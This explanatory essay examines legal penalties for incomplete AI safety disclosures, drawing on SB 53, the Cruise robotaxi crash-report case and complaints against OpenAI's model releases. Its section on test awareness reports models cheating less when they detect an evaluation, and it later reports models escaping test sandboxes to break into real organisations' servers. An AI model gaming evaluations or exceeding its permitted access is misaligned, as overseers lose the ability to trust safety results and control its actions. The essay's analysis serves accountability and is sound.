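# Retroactive Penalties for Incomplete Pre-Deployment Safety Disclosures by AI Developers

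## What developers disclose before release, and what can follow when it proves incomplete

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and disclose the results to the public, regulators and customers. Few of these readers could repeat the tests, but they rely partly on the disclosures to decide whether to permit, buy or use a model. Some disclosures later prove incomplete. A *retroactive penalty* is a sanction or financial adjustment that can follow after somebody has relied on such a disclosure. It enforces a duty that already existed when the developer made the disclosure.

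Defence contractors, buyers of insurance, reactor operators and company executives have faced penalties of this kind for decades, but the rules for AI developers are new. California's law, the first of three similar US state laws to take effect, has applied since January 2026.

### What developers disclose, and to whom

The document most people see is the *transparency report*, which developers usually publish as a "system card" or "model card". California's *SB 53* (2025) requires one at or before the release of any frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, the report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. Because a summary always leaves something out, an omission cannot by itself be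 the offence.

System cards contain both measurements and judgements, and a judgement is harder to call incomplete than a set of measurements, because people who have read the same evidence may disagree with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model sold with two levels of safeguards, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, with some stated uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the next model did not speed up AI research enough to cross a risk threshold, and cited an estimate by the testing organisation METR that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times. That estimate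 concerned a different internal model, so the dispute is over what to infer from it, and it was possible only because METR's figure was public.

A *frontier AI framework* is the developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Unlike the system card, which reports on work already done, it commits the developer to run certain assessments and act on the results. Under the three state laws, failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

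Regulators also receive reports that the public never sees. California's emergency-services office gets periodic summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, and the EU's AI Office gets a detailed report on each of the most capable models. Because these reports are confidential, developers can say more in them, but fewer readers can notice a gap. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither regime specifies what developers must reveal about internal use. They suggest giving high-level summaries to the public and the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted outsiders. Until the required content is settled, it will be difficult to prove that a report was incomplete.

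The last kind of disclosure is a vendor's answers to a buyer's questions, which can reveal little. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the FactSheet, a form of 23 open-ended questions that a coalition of US state and local governments gives to companies selling them AI. Of 39 completed forms, 21 gave no performance results, and 22 received the lowest possible score for what they revealed about training data. The coalition mainly checks that the form is complete and does not test whether the answers are accurate. Vendors told the researchers that they treated the forms partly as advertising because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable registry, so in a later dispute a court would first have to decide whether a phrase like "high accuracy" was a factual statement or a sales pitch.

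### Four ways of being incomplete

Sometimes a developer has a result and leaves it out, which is the clearest case of incomplete disclosure but among the hardest to detect from outside. Of the 21 FactSheets without results, 18 named a performance metric and gave no number for it. A reader cannot tell whether those vendors withheld a poor result or never measured the metric. Only internal records or an employee can show which, and this is why SB 53 makes developers who redact a published document keep the unredacted information for five years.

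A developer may also have promised a test and not run it. A missing outside test leaves a gap in the disclosure only if the developer had committed to the test, in its framework or in a contract, or if its report let readers believe that the test took place. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's evaluator of advanced models, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. That refusal alone would not make the disclosure incomplete.

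A developer can also run a test and report it faithfully, but the test may miss what the model can do. One common cause is what evaluators call *under-elicitation*, when testers use weaker prompts or tools, or have less patience, than a determined user later will. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, tells developers to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

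Finally, a report may have been accurate when published, but the model or its safeguards may have changed since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and its changelog of 11 June records a revised account of one set of safeguards, because the first text had described their initial version. Whether such a change puts a developer in breach depends on whether it has a duty to update its report as well as a duty to be accurate. The EU code includes both duties, and a revised report can be triggered by more training after release, new tools, more computing power per answer, or the discovery that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

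### When the model detects the test

Test awareness can make even an honest and competent evaluation misleading, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is a well-documented example. Its output mentioned the possibility of being in a test more often than that of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also had an investigator examine transcripts of automated behaviour audits with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript for whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,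 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored high enough to indicate that it had, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

It is less clear how those figures affect the safety results. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to the top of a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for the previous version barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the result tentative. The effect can also go the other way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that reasoned a great deal about being evaluated respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests.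 So a developer cannot correct its results by lowering them by a fixed amount.

With this sort of gap, I think developers are mostly blameless for the wrong number but not for failing to disclose the doubt about it, because by late 2026 every large developer knew of the problem.

Anthropic published its awareness figures, which alerts readers to the issue. The narrower complaint from cheema is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic either measured this and left out the result, or never ran the test, which it may not have promised to do.

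This problem is unlikely to go away. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary, but that the main safeguards have to be staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. If that is right, a penalty tied only to what a developer stated on release day will miss a growing share of what matters.

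### What can follow

Five consequences recur across the AI rules and the older regimes.

| Consequence | What happens | What sets its size |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The developer pays the state | The limits in the law and the gravity of the breach |
| Price correction | The seller refunds part of the price | The gap between the price paid and the price the buyer would have agreed with the full facts |
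| Damages | The developer compensates someone who relied on the disclosure and lost by it | The provable loss, which some statutes multiply |
| Withdrawal of approval | A regulator suspends or cancels permission to sell or operate | The business lost while the permission is gone |
| Clawback | An executive returns pay already received | The pay that rested on the wrong figures or facts |

These consequences serve different purposes. A price correction can be due even if everyone acted honestly, and it leaves the seller roughly where full disclosure would have left it. A fine leaves the seller worse off than that. Withdrawal of approval has no set amount, but it can cost a company that depends on one product more than any fine. Clawback applies to the individuals who ran the company, while the other four apply to the company itself.

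### Fault

Laws also differ in what degree of fault an enforcer must prove. Suppose a developer reports in its system card that the model gave testers no meaningful help with making a nerve agent, and an outside group later gets such help from it.

Under *strict liability*, a developer is liable for a wrong statement even if it was careful and honest. Under *negligence*, it is liable only if a reasonable developer would have tested better. Common industry practice does not settle what is reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner was at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By that reasoning, a developer could be negligent for skipping a cheap test even if none of its rivals runs it.

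*Recklessness* requires more, in that staff must have seen signs that the test was broken and published the result anyway. *Knowledge* requires that somebody knew of the contrary result. Lawyers call the guilty state of mind that a law demands *scienter*, and under American fraud statutes, actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness often satisfies it. Deliberate ignorance is included because a rule that punished only knowledge would reward companies for not looking.

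A developer that leaves out a test result will usually be liable even under a knowledge standard, if the enforcer can find the result. If the developer was instead misled by a test that the model recognized as a test, it will often be liable only under strict liability. Many laws soften whichever standard they use with a *good-faith exception*. California's covers statements that were both honest and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless developer can still be penalized, much as it would be under negligence.

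### Materiality, and what the developer could have known

No regime punishes every gap in a disclosure. The changelog for Claude Fable 5 also records corrected chart labels and a switch to American spelling, and nobody's decision depended on those. A missing fact is *material* if it would have mattered to the decision of the person who relied on the disclosure. The US Supreme Court set out the best-known version of this test, for company shareholders, in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976): a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would think it important in deciding how to vote. For events that may never happen, the court later weighed probability against magnitude, in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). This later test suits catastrophic risk. If a model gives dangerous help in one attempt out of fifty, that fact is material even though the rate is low.

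The harder question is whose decision counts. A result about pathogens matters little to a city buying software to sort building permits but a great deal to a safety regulator. A public system card has no particular reader, so an enforcer has to assume one. SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk but does not define "materially."

When a developer makes a safety disclosure, its stored records contain information that its staff have not read, and better tests would reveal more. The Indian Express reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached the internet from misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later described four such incidents and a wider scan, in which an AI model reviewed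 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged. The scan found no others as severe. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

Anthropic disclosed all this itself, but the evidence was in transcripts before anyone noticed it. A knowledge standard would excuse a developer in that position, but strict liability would not. Under a negligence standard, liability would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have searched its logs sooner. As AI makes it easier to search millions of transcripts, failing to notice such evidence becomes harder to excuse.

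### Harm, and the word "retroactive"

A penalty for incomplete disclosure differs from liability for harm because the breach is complete once the developer publishes a materially misleading report, even if the model never injures anyone. California's penalty, for example, requires no injury. Liability for harm requires a victim and a causal link between the developer's conduct and the injury, and a developer that accurately described a dangerous model may still owe compensation to the people the model hurts. Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy about testing makes it hard to establish liability when harm occurs, so a duty to keep and publish records also helps injured people.

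Lawyers usually call a law "retroactive" when it applies to conduct that was lawful at the time, which the US Constitution forbids for criminal punishment. The penalties discussed here come late, but they punish conduct that was already unlawful. A system card from the summer of 2025 cannot violate SB 53 because the duty did not yet exist. A developer can be penalized for an omission from a February 2026 card even if it is discovered two years later, subject to any time limit on bringing the case. A court could still apply the standard of care retroactively if it judged a 2026 test by the methods of 2028. California's good-faith exception guards against that because it depends on whether the statement was reasonable when the developer made it.

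## Cruise: penalties for an incomplete crash report

The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), provides an unusually full public record of what can follow an incomplete AI safety disclosure. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise's first accounts to the press and to its main regulators left out the dragging. Cruise made these reports after an accident rather than before a release, but the permits it needed to run cars without drivers depended on honest safety information. Three regulators, federal prosecutors and a group of investors acted on the same omission, each under a different law.

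### The crash and the day after

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that a person was underneath, so the car began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

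Much of what is known about the next hours comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for Cruise and GM. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise (2024) released the firm's report in January.

At 3:45 a.m. a director at Cruise posted in a company chat channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. More than 100 people joined a 6 a.m. crisis meeting that covered the movement, and at 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to the full 45-second recording from nine cameras. By then Cruise had told reporters that its car came to a complete stop on impact. The company's leaders, focused on correcting early news stories that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, decided not to amend the statement. Press officers repeated it well into the afternoon and showed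 reporters a clip that stopped at the point of impact.

Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" in meetings with officials. Staff would play the full recording, explain little and wait for questions, but this failed in a different way at each meeting.

- **The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)**, the federal road safety agency, met Cruise at 10:30 a.m. The video kept freezing, and nobody mentioned the dragging, although notes from a preparatory call that morning describe the car's movement as the "biggest issue". Cruise sent the agency the full recording at 1:40 p.m. An hour later it filed the written crash report that the agency requires within a day, and the report left the dragging out.
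- **The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)**, which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise at 11:30 a.m. Its officials recalled a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended recalled playing the whole recording over a poor connection, and a forensic check of the computer settled nothing. Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute beside the point, because nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging.
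- **The California Public Utilities Commission**, which authorises paid rides, got a phone call. The Cruise employee did not mention the dragging. He recalled offering to show the recording, and the commission's analyst recalled no such offer.
- **San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials** saw the recording at 3:30 p.m. with no technical trouble. They noticed the car move again, had the video replayed several times and asked whether the woman was underneath. Cruise said yes.

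On 6 October, the public first learned of the dragging from Forbes, which quoted the president of the city's Board of Supervisors. Cruise had chosen not to answer the magazine's questions. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, and NHTSA saw it in the recording. Cruise published its own account on 24 October, the day it lost its permits.

### The suspended permits

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and driverless testing but left it free to test with a safety driver. *Order of Suspension* (2023), which covers the commercial permit, cites a regulation that applies when a manufacturer "has misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology. The department treated silence in a meeting as a misrepresentation. It did not allege intent, impose a fine, or set an end date. Cruise could apply for reinstatement once it had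 corrected the deficiencies, and it had to explain, among other things, why it had not shared complete data at the start. Asking for a hearing would not have delayed the suspension.

The DMV also found that the cars were not safe for the public, so the case cannot show that Cruise would have lost its permits for an omission alone. The omission was clearly a major factor, though. The DMV had the full recording by 13 October. According to Cruise staff, at a meeting three days later a DMV official said the company had misled them, and a highway patrol official said Cruise had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts.

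When the DMV permit lapsed, Cruise's authority from the utilities commission to carry passengers without a driver automatically lapsed too. The commission had voted to expand that service as recently as August, in its *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023).

### Fines that needed no proof of intent

In December 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties. The commission's Rule 1.1 forbids misleading the commission with a false statement, which the ruling interprets to include omitting essential facts, whether or not there is intent to mislead. According to the ruling, the commission lacked the full story for fifteen days, from 3 to 18 October. The ruling also objected to Cruise's blog post of 24 October,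 which claimed that the company had "proactively shared information" with its regulators.

The commission had asked for the video on 5 October and given Cruise until the 19th to answer. Cruise answered on the 19th, within the deadline, but still faced a penalty for each day before that because it had a duty to volunteer the facts, not just to answer questions on time.

Cruise first offered $75,000. In January 2024 an administrative law judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked why it should not pay $112,500 ($7,500 for each of the fifteen days), and the commission approved a settlement for that amount on 20 June, as Chiem (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*. This was the maximum under one section of the state code, though news reports called it simply the maximum. The December ruling also listed a general penalty of up to $100,000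 per offence, which would come to $1.5 million over fifteen days, although that section applies only where the law provides no other penalty.

NHTSA's case concerned the written reports required by its Standing General Order, in which operators of automated cars must describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day report and again out of its ten-day report, in which it told the agency that there were no updates. A paralegal prepared the ten-day report after asking colleagues whether there was any news of the incident or the pedestrian. One colleague replied "unfortunately no", referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition, and no lawyer reviewed the filing. Cruise corrected the record on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

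Cruise paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on 26 September 2024. A breach of the reporting order alone can lead to a civil penalty, and each day can count as a separate violation. The agency also asserted that Cruise knew of the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise had to submit a plan for better reporting and accept at least two years of closer oversight, with regular reports on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. It reviewed its earlier crash reports and added detail to four. In return, the agency released it from civil penalties over every report it had filed under the reporting order up to the signing date, which gave Cruise a reason to look for old gaps before it signed.

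NHTSA already had the full recording when Cruise's first incomplete report arrived, but the penalty still applied. Providing the recording did not excuse Cruise from describing the most important event in it.

### The criminal charge

In November 2024 prosecutors charged Cruise under a law that does require intent, accusing it of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise admitted the charge and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors do not pursue the charge as long as the company keeps to agreed terms. The terms were a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme, cooperation and annual progress reports. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* gives several reasons for the lenient outcome. Cruise had investigated itself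 thoroughly and published the findings, had shared privileged documents, and no longer employed the people it identified as responsible. None of the announced terms required anyone to return pay.

The admission is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. The firm worked for the companies under investigation and said its findings could change. The charge also covered intent to influence an investigation, which may be easier to prove than a plan to hide the truth. Because Cruise settled, no court weighed the evidence.

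A trial would have had to decide whose intent counted. The paralegal who drafted the one-day report told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about the dragging. The deputy general counsel who was supposed to approve the draft did know, and notes from the morning call recorded her view of the "biggest issue". The writer of a system card could easily be unaware of what colleagues know too, because the card draws on the work of many teams. A law that requires proof of intent gives a company some protection when its staff do not share what they know.

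### The investors' suit

GM shareholders sued in December 2023 under the federal securities laws, claiming that GM, Cruise and several executives had misled them about the technology and the crash. To win, they have to prove that the defendants made a false or misleading statement of a material fact, intending to deceive or acting recklessly, and that shareholders lost money when the truth came out. The class covers people who bought GM securities between February 2021 and November 2023, according to the opinion in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* on FindLaw.

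On 28 March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar let part of the case go forward. Cruise had called its cars "fully driverless" and "Level 4", and argued that the two phrases meant the same thing. The judge disagreed, as *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains. A reasonable investor would take "fully driverless" to mean that no safety driver sat in the car, which was true. "Level 4" comes from a scale published by SAE, an engineering standards body, and describes a car that does all the driving itself under set conditions, with no human ready to take over. That definition gave the court a more specific standard than "fully driverless" did for judging whether Cruise's claim was false.

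The court also allowed claims over Cruise's statements about the crash to proceed. Cruise had publicly suggested that its car stopped on impact, while federal and state rules required it to tell regulators what had actually happened. The court found the difference between the two accounts enough to plead that the public one was false. The difference also supported scienter, because Cruise could hardly claim not to know facts it had to establish for regulators. Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025) quotes the judge as finding it plausible that Cruise and its cofounder misdirected investors "to cover up the truth".

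Under a 1995 rule, investors must plead facts that raise a strong inference of scienter, and they generally cannot demand a company's internal documents until they have done so. Regulatory records matter so much at this stage because official filings and orders are among the few detailed sources open to investors. Regulators' actions can also help to show loss. *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, by the investors' lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow, lists the loss of the permits and the news of NHTSA's investigation among the events that revealed the truth to the market.

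The ruling decided only that the claims were plausible. On 11 February 2026 the same court dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, their law firm. The investors continued with the rest of the case and in late May asked the judge to certify them as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*. Courts often dismiss parts of such suits early. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) examined nine rulings on motions to dismiss AI-related securities class actions, and all nine dismissed at least part of the case.

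### What the omission cost

| Who acted | When | State of mind required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | None | Driverless permits suspended, no fine |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | None | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | None | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | Intent to impede, obstruct or influence | $500,000 |
| Investors | Sued December 2023 | Knowledge or recklessness | Undecided |

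The three payments total about $2.1 million. The only one that required proof of intent was a third the size of NHTSA's. The suspension was the costliest measure, and it involved neither a fine nor a finding of intent. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars. Cruise also laid off staff throughout the company and replaced its senior managers. Testing resumed in 2024 with safety drivers back in the cars. According to EVMagz, GM agreed that year to put in another $850 million, about 400 times the three payments combined. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

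Not all of these consequences resulted from the omission. GM was already paying for Cruise's losses, and a car that drags a pedestrian would probably have led to a recall even if Cruise had told every regulator within the hour. The Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* notes that Cruise also reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with the injured woman. That settlement was for her injuries, not the incomplete report. Still, Cruise could easily have absorbed the fines, but it could not run its business without the permits.

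### What carries over to AI developers

Cruise knew the crucial fact within hours and left it out of its report, so the case offers little guidance on a developer whose tests were too weak to find a danger. The omission was discovered because a 45-second recording existed and officials could demand to see it. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the developer's store of test transcripts, and an agency would have to know what to ask for.

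The practice of checking a company's public statements against its mandatory reports applies more directly to AI developers. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, expect transparency reports and incident reports to be used this way. In their example, a developer's transparency report describes incident reporting for one family of models, while its chief executive tells investors that the process covers every system built on those models. Either statement alone might go unnoticed, but customers who relied on the broader claim could bring claims under consumer protection law.

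They also advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public, because a court is less likely to measure it against a defined standard. That advice is sensible for a company's lawyers but bad for anyone who wants to learn about a model's risks. Cruise's use of "Level 4" exposed it to a lawsuit because the term was a definite claim to investors. A developer takes on a similar legal risk if it reports that a model is below a defined risk threshold, and mostly avoids that risk if it calls the model "safe and responsible" instead. Investor lawsuits would therefore push developers to be vague unless another law requires them to be specific.

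The DMV's power to suspend Cruise's permits has no ready counterpart for AI developers. It worked because Cruise needed permission every day its cars were on the road, and the rules made honest safety information a condition of that permission. SB 53 lets California fine a developer, but the state has no permit to suspend because developers don't need one to release a model.

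## California's SB 53 and the complaints against OpenAI

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of violating the act. The group made a second accusation in September. No court has ruled on either accusation, but they show how the act's penalties would apply to actual system cards.

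### Four grounds for a fine

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) reproduces the penalty section, which is only two sentences long. A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish, or to send to the state, a compliant document that the act requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it follows its own framework
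- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the state Attorney General can sue under this section, but a customer, an injured person or a group like the Midas Project can send evidence to the Attorney General's office.

The section does not define severity and sets no minimum fine. A judge could consider how dangerous the model was, how long the gap lasted or whether the developer hid it. Materiality separates trivial misstatements from serious ones, but for incomplete documents a judge would have to make that distinction through severity. The act requires a transparency report to list the languages a model supports and to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments. A report that leaves out either one fails to comply, and only the size of the fine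 would differ.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section covers only developers with revenue above $500 million (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A smaller developer that lied about its frontier model's dangers would therefore break the act without owing a fine under it.

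### Where good faith counts

The good-faith exception is in the subdivision on false statements and applies only there. The other three grounds contain no words about intent, knowledge or care, so on their face they impose something close to strict liability.

SB 53 is harsher on a missing test result than on a wrong one. If a developer tests whether a model can help with pathogens, as its framework requires, but an employee accidentally leaves the summary out of the system card, the report does not comply, and nothing in the act excuses an honest omission. If the summary is included but the testers used weak prompts and missed a dangerous ability, the report still contains the required summary of the assessment and its result. To win a fine, the state would probably have to argue that the result was a misleading statement, and the developer could respond that its testing was reasonable at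 the time. A developer that runs a poor test and reports it faithfully is therefore fairly safe from a fine unless its framework promised a better test.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state does not have to prove that a late report was deliberate, but the deadline may never begin for a developer that never searches its logs.

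Because a developer writes its own framework, it has a lot of control over how strictly the framework binds it. If it promises to run a particular assessment before every release, any release without that assessment is a breach, whatever the reason. If it promises only reasonable efforts, the state would have to show that its efforts were unreasonable. No court has yet interpreted the act, and one might read some requirement of fault into it.

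Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 does not expressly require developers to correct a transparency report that later evidence shows to be wrong. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and it may amend an incident report. The act also has no safe harbour for developers that find and fix their own omissions, although a judge could consider a violation less severe if the developer corrected it promptly.

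### How the cap fell to $1 million

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom had asked a group of experts for recommendations, which SB 53 was meant to carry out. Legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million by the time a state Assembly committee considered the final version on 11 September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this cut among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents.

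Several of the other changes also reduced the chance of a fine. Legislators added the good-faith exception and dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that became important the following summer. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, though Anthropic supported the bill while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

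Without audits, the state has no routine way to learn that a developer has broken its framework. The advocacy group ARI, which argues that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Both complaints against OpenAI came from outsiders who compared public documents. This method works well for finding broken promises, but it cannot reveal test results that a company did not disclose.

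### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out risk levels and the safeguards for each. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

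OpenAI did not claim to have put all those safeguards in place, but argued that they were unnecessary because the framework requires them only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this.

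The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have cleared up any doubt before release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that OpenAI said in the safety report's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the "high" rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

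These facts could support two claims under SB 53. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI would have failed to comply with it, and the act's text does not excuse an honest misreading. The sentence in the introduction could also be a misleading statement about compliance. Against that second claim, OpenAI could argue that it acted in good faith and cite page 29 as evidence that it had not hidden the problem.

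The outcome of the case would depend mostly on who bears the risk of unclear drafting. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to interpret penalty provisions narrowly, which would help it. SB 53 does not settle which approach applies to a document that a company writes for itself but the state enforces with fines.

OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending its framework first. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a plain reading, a developer could change a rule, release a model the next day and publish the new rule weeks later.

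### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. It commits the company to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In each category the model receives a risk tier from one to three, and each tier has its own safeguards.

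The Midas Project's second complaint is that OpenAI then released three models without assigning any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). They were the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentions the tiers or has a section for any of the four categories.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber risk, its highest level, so it had not ignored that danger.

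This complaint is stronger than the one from February because it depends much less on interpretation. OpenAI promised tiers in its published framework, but its system cards have none. Either OpenAI assigned the tiers internally and left them out of the system cards, in which case the cards probably lack results that SB 53 requires them to summarise, or it never assigned them and so broke its framework. The most promising defence is that the older assessments served the same purpose under different names. That is plausible for cyber risk but much weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk.

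The gap in that category was also hard to dismiss as a technicality, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models escaped from a test environment during an evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Forlini quotes no explanation from OpenAI for publishing a legally binding set of tiers and then not using it.

### How large the fine could be

SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, and the maximum fine depends almost entirely on how violations are counted. The table applies several ways of counting to the September complaint.

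| What counts as one violation | Violations | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole failure to use the tiers | 1 | $1 million |
| Each model released | 3 | $3 million |
| Each model, once for the broken framework and once for the incomplete report | 6 | $6 million |
| Each missing tier, at four per model | 12 | $12 million |
| Each missing tier, under both grounds | 24 | $24 million |
| Each report, for each of 30 days that it stays incomplete | 90 | $90 million |

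Counting each day as a separate violation has the least support. Nolan reported that penalties could depend on how long a violation lasted, but the penalty section mentions only severity. By contrast, the federal order under which Cruise paid its largest fine expressly allows each day to count separately. Counting each missing tier as a violation is possible for a breach of the framework, since OpenAI made a separate commitment in each category. This fits an incomplete document less well, because a report with four omissions is still one noncompliant report.

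The most likely ceiling therefore seems to be $3 million to $6 million, with the lower figure applying if a court refused to fine the same omission twice. Alleged violations involving GPT-5.3-Codex could add $1 million for the framework and another $1 million for a misleading statement. The resulting maximum of $8 million is about 0.001% of the $730 billion at which Gallagher says investors valued OpenAI. Under the original cap, the total would have been $80 million.

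### Rules that developers write for themselves

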